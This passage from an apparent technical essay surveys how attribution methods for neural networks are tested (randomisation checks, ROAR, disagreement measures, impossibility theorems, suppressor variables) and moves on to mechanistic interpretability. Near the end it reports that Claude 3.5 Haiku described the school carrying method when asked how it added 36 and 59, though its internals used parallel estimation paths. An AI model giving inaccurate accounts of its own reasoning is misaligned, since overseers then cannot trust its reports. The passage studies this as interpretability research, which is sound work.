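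Adebayo and colleagues found much the same in image classifiers. Randomising the weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but barely changed those from guided backpropagation. With gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the image. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

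Many people took these results as a reason to drop the methods that failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task could explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete images. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

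Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. One is that noise does extremely well. The test often compares maps A and B by the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are. One factor in its formula is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, C is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.6, this factor is about 0.6. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about 0, which reduces the factor to 0.005. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that outputs pure noise gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that the plain gradient does well.

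The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, no layers above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give that patch a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, and found that its scores for the 1,000 classes were still correlated with the original ones.

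They also ran an ablation test that replaced patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse than these methods when the weights were randomised. Randomising the weights can therefore help rule out a method whose maps never change on any task, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

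### Strange inputs, and retraining on them

A more basic problem with all the ablation tests is that they run the model on unrealistic inputs, like those that baselines can create. When the output falls, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may just be responding unpredictably to a strange input.

Suppose deleting the five highest-scoring words from a film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.5. If deleting five random words lowers it to 0.6, most of the drop may have nothing to do with the ranking. It is therefore important to compare every method with random scores, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing the top words may leave stranger text than removing random ones.

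Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with this by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018):

1. Score the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Do this five times, because training involves chance.
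4. Repeat with larger shares.

The altered images now resemble the new network's training data. If the network's accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have contained information that it could not get from the remaining pixels.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for deep networks, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest lowered accuracy much more.

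ROAR evaluates new networks instead of the one that produced the scores, so this is weaker evidence against the first three methods than it looks. Suppose a lender's table records income in dollars in one column and in euros in another, and the model uses only the dollar column. A faithful attribution gives the euro column a score of zero. If we remove the dollar column and retrain, the new model can use the euro column and be just as accurate, so the faithful attribution appears to have failed. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) also observes that ROAR is better at showing whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

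ROAR also favours blurry maps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a method with fine-grained maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but matched it once its maps were smoothed. This is a problem because, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) explain in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurring a map without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model, yet it often improves the ROAR result. They found that blurrier maps consistently did better on three image datasets, and saw the same pattern in a variant called ROAD. ROAR can still help show which parts of the data are informative, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to explain one particular model and may not be able to retrain it.

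### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a task where they know what a successful model must use. *Zorro* (2021) uses artificial networks of linked points, some of which have a five-point "house" attached. A model learns to recognise the house, so a good explanation should select the house's five points. If a method's five highest-ranked points include four of these, it has found 80% of the house.

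Yona and Greenfeld built image tasks on this principle. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso but not baboon. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network, and both photographs for networks that had not learned the task.

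But the known answer describes the intended way to do the task, and a model may do it another way. Yona and Greenfeld could be fairly sure of the right maps for their digit tasks, because the networks were 99% accurate and had to look at one object and ignore the other. The network for the paired photographs was only about 77% accurate, so it probably did not use the intended object correctly for some pairs. A map that missed the espresso in one of those cases could reflect a bad decision accurately. A method that works on artificial data may also fail on a large model with real inputs, where researchers rarely have a known answer.

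### Equal retained information, and training with masks

Huang and Chan (2026) examined an ablation test that randomly removes words from a prompt, keeping each with a probability equal to its score. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it keeps more of the text for methods that give higher scores overall. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. The random scores then got 0.132 on the test's sufficiency measure, where higher is better, while Integrated Gradients got 0.089.

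Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Without the correction, the test keeps an average of 1.26 words for the first method and 1.8 for the second. If π is 0.6, α is 1/2 for the first method and 1 for the second. Both methods then have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so they get the same result.

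Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods with random scores in this way, using two language models and values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. This could mean that the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

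Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for comprehensiveness on both models, but on one it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. On that model, random scores averaged 0.499, level with Integrated Gradients and ahead of the plain gradient. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still be unlike natural text.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change the model instead of the test. They regard an attribution as faithful only for a stated set of changes to the model or its input, and only if it meets two conditions:

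- **Agreement:** the scores predict the measured effects of those changes to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered those kinds of change.

The Shapley values for the loan applicant at (1, 1) meet the first condition for all three ablations only if the tolerance is at least 0.5. Under the second condition, removing words from an ordinary language model's prompt is usually not a valid test, whatever the result.

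Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, learns by restoring text in which a random share of the tokens is masked. A mask is therefore a baseline the model has seen in training, where it marks missing information. To score an input token, its developers replace the token with a mask and measure how far the output token's score falls. They report that the model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train.

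Training with masks addresses validity, but we still have to test whether the scores agree with the model's behaviour. The scores are a form of leave-one-out, so by definition they match the effect of masking one token. They can still miss a fact that the prompt states twice, because masking one mention leaves the other in place. A model that has learned to fill gaps can also infer a masked word from its neighbours, much as in the conditional definition of absence, so masking one word of a familiar phrase may have little effect even if the model used that word. Only people who can train or fine-tune the model can use this approach.

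### How far the methods disagree

Because no single test is decisive, many users run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. One of them recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

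The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share of top features that they have in common and in the same position. If one method's top three are income, debt and age, in that order, and another's are income, age and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

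They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images:

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| COMPAS records, neural network | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| News sentences, top 11 words | Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs, scored by region | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

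Some of this disagreement reflects differences in what the methods measure rather than errors. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two are meant to measure contribution, so their scores should differ whenever sensitivity and contribution differ. The high correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP also makes sense, since both fit a linear surrogate to ablations of the same regions.

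Practitioners had no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of answers about how they resolve disagreements, participants in a separate online study either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. When one of two conflicting explanations came from KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time.

Newer benchmarks have not settled which method to trust. In Huang and Chan's comparison, Integrated Gradients scored better on average than last-layer attention for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on one language model, but slightly worse for both on the other. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also warn that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

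*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. When methods conflict, it is better to check whether they measure the same sense of influence. If they do, the user can ablate the features they disagree about, using the same model and input, and see which scores predict the change in output.

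## What may be concluded from the scores

Correctly calculated scores can still mislead readers. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), income has a positive score under both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. But a higher income would not raise her loan score, which is already at the cap, and the calculation does not show that people with high incomes repay their loans.

### A positive score and a falling output

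In some models, a feature's score has the opposite sign from its slope. One example is the one-feature model f(x) = x² − x, with an input of x = 1 and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output at x = 1 is 0, and the outputs at the two baseline values are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. By completeness, the only feature must get the whole difference, 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so raising x raises the output. For the model x − x², both signs are reversed, so the score is +0.64 and raising x lowers the output.

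A score of zero can mislead in the same way. With a single baseline of 0, the first model's score is zero because f(0) and f(1) are both 0, but the slope is still +1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical study that relied on this inference. The researchers used Shapley values to examine the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took a value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. But a Shapley value is an average over combinations of rules, so it is also close to zero if a rule helps in some combinations and does equal harm in others.

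### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with both completeness and linearity, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, cannot rule out such mistakes. For linearity, the theorem requires only that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Imagine a user who wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as income changes slightly around an applicant's actual income. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them, such as "if income has a positive score, the output rises". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

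- **Specificity** is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises", for whichever rising model it handles worst.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that it correctly answers "falls", for whichever falling model it handles worst. (This is the statistician's term for a property of a test, and has nothing to do with gradients.)

The theorem states that, for every possible rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

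Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies ignore the scores and still reach the limit, since in each case sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. In the worst case, therefore, the scores are no better than guessing.

Two small models are enough to show why. Both have one feature, the input is x = 1, and the baseline is 0:

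| | Output for x from 0 to 0.8 | Output for x from 0.8 to 1.2 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Near x = 1, model A rises and model B falls, but every complete method gives both a score of 1. A rule that uses only the score must therefore return "falls" with the same probability, r, for both models. It is right about A with probability 1 − r and about B with probability r. Specificity can therefore be no higher than 1 − r and sensitivity no higher than r, so their sum is at most 1.

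The general proof does the same for any two kinds of behaviour and any score. It fixes how the model behaves near the input, then changes the function farther from the input until the average output at the baseline produces the required score. The proof assumes that the baseline has some chance of lying outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, since otherwise these changes would not affect the score. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the changed functions. Networks of ReLUs meet this condition at a moderate size, because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. Linear models do not meet it, and a user can recover a feature's weight in a linear model by dividing its score by the feature's distance from the baseline.

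The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that hardly does. Complete and linear methods can fail to do this in any neighbourhood, however small, because their scores also depend on a distant baseline. The theorem can be read as proof that a feature's contribution does not determine how sensitive the output is to that feature.

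### Trained networks

One misleading pair of models is enough to prove a worst-case theorem. Model B is a possible network, but a lender is unlikely to end up with it if the training data show repayment improving steadily with income. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the training data or the learning algorithm may add structure that makes the scores informative in practice, and they ran experiments to test this.

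They used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and computed scores for 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. This gave them the right answers to two questions: whether the output was higher, on average, when the feature went up or when it went down, and whether moving the feature changed the output by an unusually large amount.

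SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

Completeness doesn't explain the image results, since the plain gradient did no better. Those results also concern single pixels, which few users ask about. The tabular results are more relevant, but the rule used for the first question explains some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues took a score above a threshold to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Other researchers reason this way too, but the rule fails even for a linear model. In the credit score that adds 0.5 points for every thousand dollars of income, someone who earns 20 thousand gets −5 for income when the baseline is the average of 30 thousand. More income would still raise that person's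 credit score. Dividing −5 by −10, the distance from the baseline in thousands, gives the correct slope of 0.5. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but weaker evidence that trained networks' scores contain no information about direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. One extra run shows whether a particular change would raise the output. Showing that no small change matters takes more runs. Suppose we want to detect any effect of at least 0.01 when a feature rises by up to 0.05, and we know that the output never changes by more than the feature does. If there is such an effect, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, because it can't change faster than the feature. Each randomly chosen value then has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect, and 11 values together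 have at least a 91% chance. If the model ignores the feature, the test never detects an effect.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. Direct queries are therefore practical for a few named features but not for a whole photograph.

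### Features that are unrelated to the outcome

A high score also does not show that a feature carries information about what the model predicts. Suppose a blood marker averages 5 in healthy men and 3 in healthy women, and a disease that is equally common in both sexes raises it by 2. A reading of 5 is normal for a man but a sign of disease in a woman. A good model therefore needs the patient's sex as an input, although sex alone does not indicate who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, warn that a clinician who saw that sex influenced such a model could wrongly conclude that sex was a risk factor.

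Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reduce the problem to one line of algebra. The outcome is Y, and X2 is a nuisance that is independent of it. The first feature mixes the two:

X1 = Y − X2

The best model is f = X1 + X2, which recovers Y perfectly. If Y = 1 and X2 = 5, then X1 = −4. With a baseline of zero, leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give −4 to X1 and +5 to X2, so X2 gets the larger score even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

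Conditional scores do not solve this. Suppose Y and X2 follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of 0. Learning that X2 = 5 leaves the expected output at 0. Learning instead that X1 = −4 lowers it to −2, and then learning X2 raises it to 1. The conditional Shapley value of X2 is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, and that of X1 is (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor, whose noise is correlated. If c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features, the best linear classifier weights them in the ratio

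w2 / w1 = −c × s1 / s2

With c = 0.8 and s1 twice as large as s2, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times that of the informative feature. Most of the methods studied gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

The "pattern" method is an exception because it scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output equals Y, and X2 is independent of Y, so X2 gets a score of zero. But the method can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. If income appears in both dollars and euros and the model uses only the dollar column, the euro column still gets a high score.

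### True of the model

The score of +5 is correct in the sense that the model does use X2. If someone enters 0 instead of 5, the output falls from 1 to −4. Haufe and colleagues do not dispute this. They note that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that these scores will pass ablation tests of faithfulness. They object that people use the scores for purposes that require more than knowing which features the model uses. A scientist who searches for unknown causes of a disease may pursue a suppressor. An expert may reject a good model because it relies on a feature with no known link to the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex can't tell from the score whether the model uses sex as a predictor or to remove a bias from another feature.

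The disagreement is therefore about what people infer from the scores. A score of +5 correctly shows that the output depended on the input, and a method that gave zero would be wrong about this. But the score doesn't show whether the input predicts the disease.

We can see the difference by changing X2 in two ways:

| Change | X1 | X2 | Model's output | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
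| Someone enters 6 instead of 5 for X2 | −4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| X2 itself rises to 6 | −5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Entering a different number for X2 changes only what the model receives, so the outcome stays the same. The outcome also stays the same when X2 itself changes, because X1 then changes too and the two effects cancel. The score of +5 is a true causal statement about the program, but it doesn't predict what would happen if X2 itself changed.

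A link with the outcome would not establish a cause either, as the low risk of asthma patients in the pneumonia data showed.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that many disputes about explanations persist because researchers ignore such causal questions. He separates questions about the data, the model and individual decisions, and claims that complete answers to all of them require the true causal model of the system concerned. This follows largely from his definition of a complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. The requirement is easy to meet for questions about a program, since anyone who can run the program can set its inputs and observe the output, but it is hard to meet for questions about the world. Haufe and colleagues cite earlier work by Karimi and others showing that advice on how to change an outcome generally requires full knowledge of how the features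 affect one another, which observational data alone can't supply.

### Equally good models with different rankings

People also use scores to decide which features matter in general, as when a bank reports that income is the main factor in its credit decisions. This is unreliable when features are correlated. Suppose a table contains both monthly and annual income, which nearly always rise and fall together. One model may rely on the monthly figure, and another, trained on the same data with a different random seed, on the annual one. The two models predict equally well, but a correct attribution method would score monthly income higher for the first and annual income higher for the second.

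*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking without ties can be faithful to both. Such a ranking has to put one of the features first, which contradicts the model that puts the other first. The paper also reports that on a breast cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of correlated features 48% of the time, and that 68% of 77 public datasets showed some instability.

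The theorem is correct but follows almost immediately from its premise, so the measurements matter more. They come from a preprint by three independent researchers and call for some caution. Caraker and colleagues write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't hold together, but Shapley values satisfy both. A computer program checked the proofs, but not whether their assumptions describe real training. One formula predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, ensembles of decision trees will use one feature of a pair 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. Still, the basic effect is easy to reproduce, since anyone who can retrain a model can compare the rankings.

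Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging the scores and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features are useful for a task, but not an applicant whose application went through one particular model, because the average scores may not describe any of the 25 models. The researchers recognise this difference, and stress that SHAP computes the right values for each model. Their rankings also use importance averaged over a whole dataset. Retraining can change the explanation of a single decision too, but that doesn't make the explanation of the original model's decision wrong.

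### Finding shortcuts

Despite these limits, attribution has led researchers to real faults. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers with similarly high accuracy on a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of image patches. For a picture of a horse, LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network. For the older model, it mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

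Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the corner of horse pictures. The older model's output for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's stayed almost the same. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Cutting out a corner might have lowered the older model's output simply by making the pictures look strange, but that would not explain why adding a tag to the Ferrari photograph changed the answer to "horse".

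A later experiment shows why these edits were essential. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

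Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. They divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for images without it, whichever training data the network had seen. An edge detector also highlighted the watermark. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Among networks that had seen watermarks in training, whether the watermark had been informative explained only 2 to 3%.

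If the same holds for the horse pictures, LRP might have highlighted the source tag even in a model that had learned nothing from it. But Clark and colleagues' test was a hard one, because it ignored the signs of the scores, which had mattered a great deal when Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights. A watermark can also affect a network that never learned to associate it with dogs. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so a faithful map should give the watermark some importance. It is more worrying that the networks trained on the second version had an AUC of about 0.89 with or without watermarks, yet their maps highlighted the watermark nearly as strongly as those of the networks that had learned the shortcut. A heatmap can suggest where to look for a shortcut, but confirming it requires an edited image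 or a test set without the suspicious pattern.

Researchers have found similar problems in other models. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that heatmaps for a different kind of model highlighted the same source tags, as well as the bars and fences that often appear in pictures of horses. In drug discovery, according to *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design*, control calculations and attribution together showed that the predictions of graph neural networks depended largely on memorised molecules, although the networks had seemed to learn how proteins and small molecules interact.

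Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a fault that they had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps one by one for all 20 classes of object. They used a program to group the maps by similarity, and one group of aeroplane pictures had high scores along the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs to fit, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The high border scores gave the team a reason to pad the images differently, and when they did, the network's output changed strongly.

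## From influential inputs to internal mechanisms

The aeroplane heatmaps did not show what the network computed from the padding, and better heatmaps would not have shown it either. An attribution describes how an output depends on the inputs, and quite different computations can produce the same dependence.

### Two networks with the same scores

Suppose two engineers each build a small neural network to compute the loan score, min(1, s), where s is the weighted sum x1 + 2·x2. The function relu(z) returns the larger of z and 0.

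- Network A: 1 − relu(1 − s)
- Network B: relu(s) − relu(s − 1)

Network A starts from a full score of 1 and subtracts the amount by which the applicant falls short. Network B starts from the applicant's points and subtracts any excess over 1. Each relu is a hidden unit, which holds an intermediate value between input and output. The hidden units of the two networks have different values for the same person:

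| Applicant | s | A's hidden unit | B's hidden units | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 |

The outputs agree for every s of 0 or more, which covers every applicant whose income and repayment values lie between 0 and 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values use the networks only at points in that range. For the applicant at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients therefore gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3 for both networks, and the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both. Even DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which can give different scores to differently written networks, gives 1/3 and 2/3 for both.

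Implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, requires a method to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. This is an advantage for someone who asks which inputs mattered, because the answer should not change when an engineer rewrites the code. But it also means that the scores cannot contain any information about which of the two networks produced the output. Using more steps or samples makes the scores more accurate but does not add this information.

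An unusual input can still separate networks A and B. If the lender starts to record debts as negative income, an applicant at (−1, 0) scores −1 with network A and 0 with network B. But some pairs of networks agree on every input. For example, dropping the first relu from network B gives s − relu(s − 1), which equals network A's output for negative values of s too. For the applicant at (1, 1), this new network computes 3 − 2 and network A computes 1 − 0. Only someone who looks at the hidden units can tell which of the two the lender is using.

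### Two ways to add on a clock face

Trained networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that had learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12 and usually learned to represent them as points on a circle. The networks then used the circle in two different procedures.

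The "Clock" procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles of the two points and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires the network to multiply the points' coordinates, which it can do with attention.

The "Pizza" procedure finds the midpoint of the two points and determines which slice of the disc contains it. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre to 2. The procedure fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet.

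This weakness shows up in the formulas. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers. For inputs a and b, each procedure gives every candidate answer c a score:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0.87 when adding 1 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, but 0 when adding 1 and 7. The networks used several circles with the numbers in different orders, which compensated for this. A Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. For single circles from this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

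A list of influential inputs would be the same for both kinds of network, since the answer always depends on both numbers. However, the networks agree only on the final answer and don't compute exactly the same function. They give the candidate answers different scores, so their gradients differ too. As evidence, Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients for the two input numbers and found an average similarity of 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network (1 means that the gradients point in the same direction). The Pizza procedure should give a value close to 1, because it depends only on the midpoint of the two points. Gradients can therefore help people choose between mechanisms that would produce different gradients, but someone first has to think of the mechanisms.

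Other researchers doubt that these are two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, analysed neurons in groups instead of one by one, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm, with representations of equivalent shape. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons favoured roughly 15 of the 59 possible answers, spaced about four apart. Other groups used other spacings, so together the groups could single out one answer. A Clock network showed the same pattern.

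Both sides can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. One kind of network multiplies where the other takes absolute values, but in both kinds, groups of neurons may narrow down the answer in the same way. A claim about a network's mechanism therefore needs a stated level of description, much as an attribution needs a stated baseline.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, computed 36 + 59. One path through the model estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. A parallel path determined that the total had to end in 5 because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The model then combined the two results into 95.

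When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They checked the model's internal steps on this longer prompt and found the same parallel paths. Their explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add through a separate process that did not require it to follow them.

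The self-report was right about the inputs but wrong about the method. Ablating digits could not have exposed this error, because the school method and the parallel paths both use all four digits.

### Finding internal features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the search for a mechanism as a cycle. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the proposal and start again.

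Single neurons are usually poor parts to start from. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activations, the values of its internal units for a given input, as a combination of internal features. These are parts of the model's computation, unlike the input features that attributions score. Training rewards the second network for reproducing the activations accurately and using few internal features at a time.

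*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used on Claude. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the parts of the model that process each token separately and leaves attention in place. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

People then have to work out what each internal feature represents, mostly by reading texts that activate it, and they can easily get it wrong. Addition is unusual because Ameisen and colleagues could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which exposed mistakes in their earlier labels. For instance, they had thought one feature represented a total ending in 5, but it responded only when a 6 and a 9 were added. They expect such errors to be worse for subjects less orderly than arithmetic.

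### Replacing activations

An internal feature can be active without affecting the output, so researchers change its value and check whether the output changes. In one common test, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another.

Suppose we run network A on the applicant at (1, 1), but change the hidden unit's value from 0 to 0.6, its value for the applicant at (0.2, 0.1). The output becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is exactly the second applicant's score, so the whole difference between the two applicants' scores passes through this unit.

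In network B, by contrast, replacing only the first unit's value gives an output of 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and replacing only the second gives 3 − 0 = 3. We have to replace both to get 0.4. The test therefore distinguishes two networks that no input score could distinguish. But no applicant within the recorded range could get a score of −1.6 or 3, so this test, like ablating inputs, can put a network into a condition that never occurs in normal use.

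Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". Internal features for Texas were active, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An input attribution could have given high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but could not have shown that the model identified the state before naming its capital.

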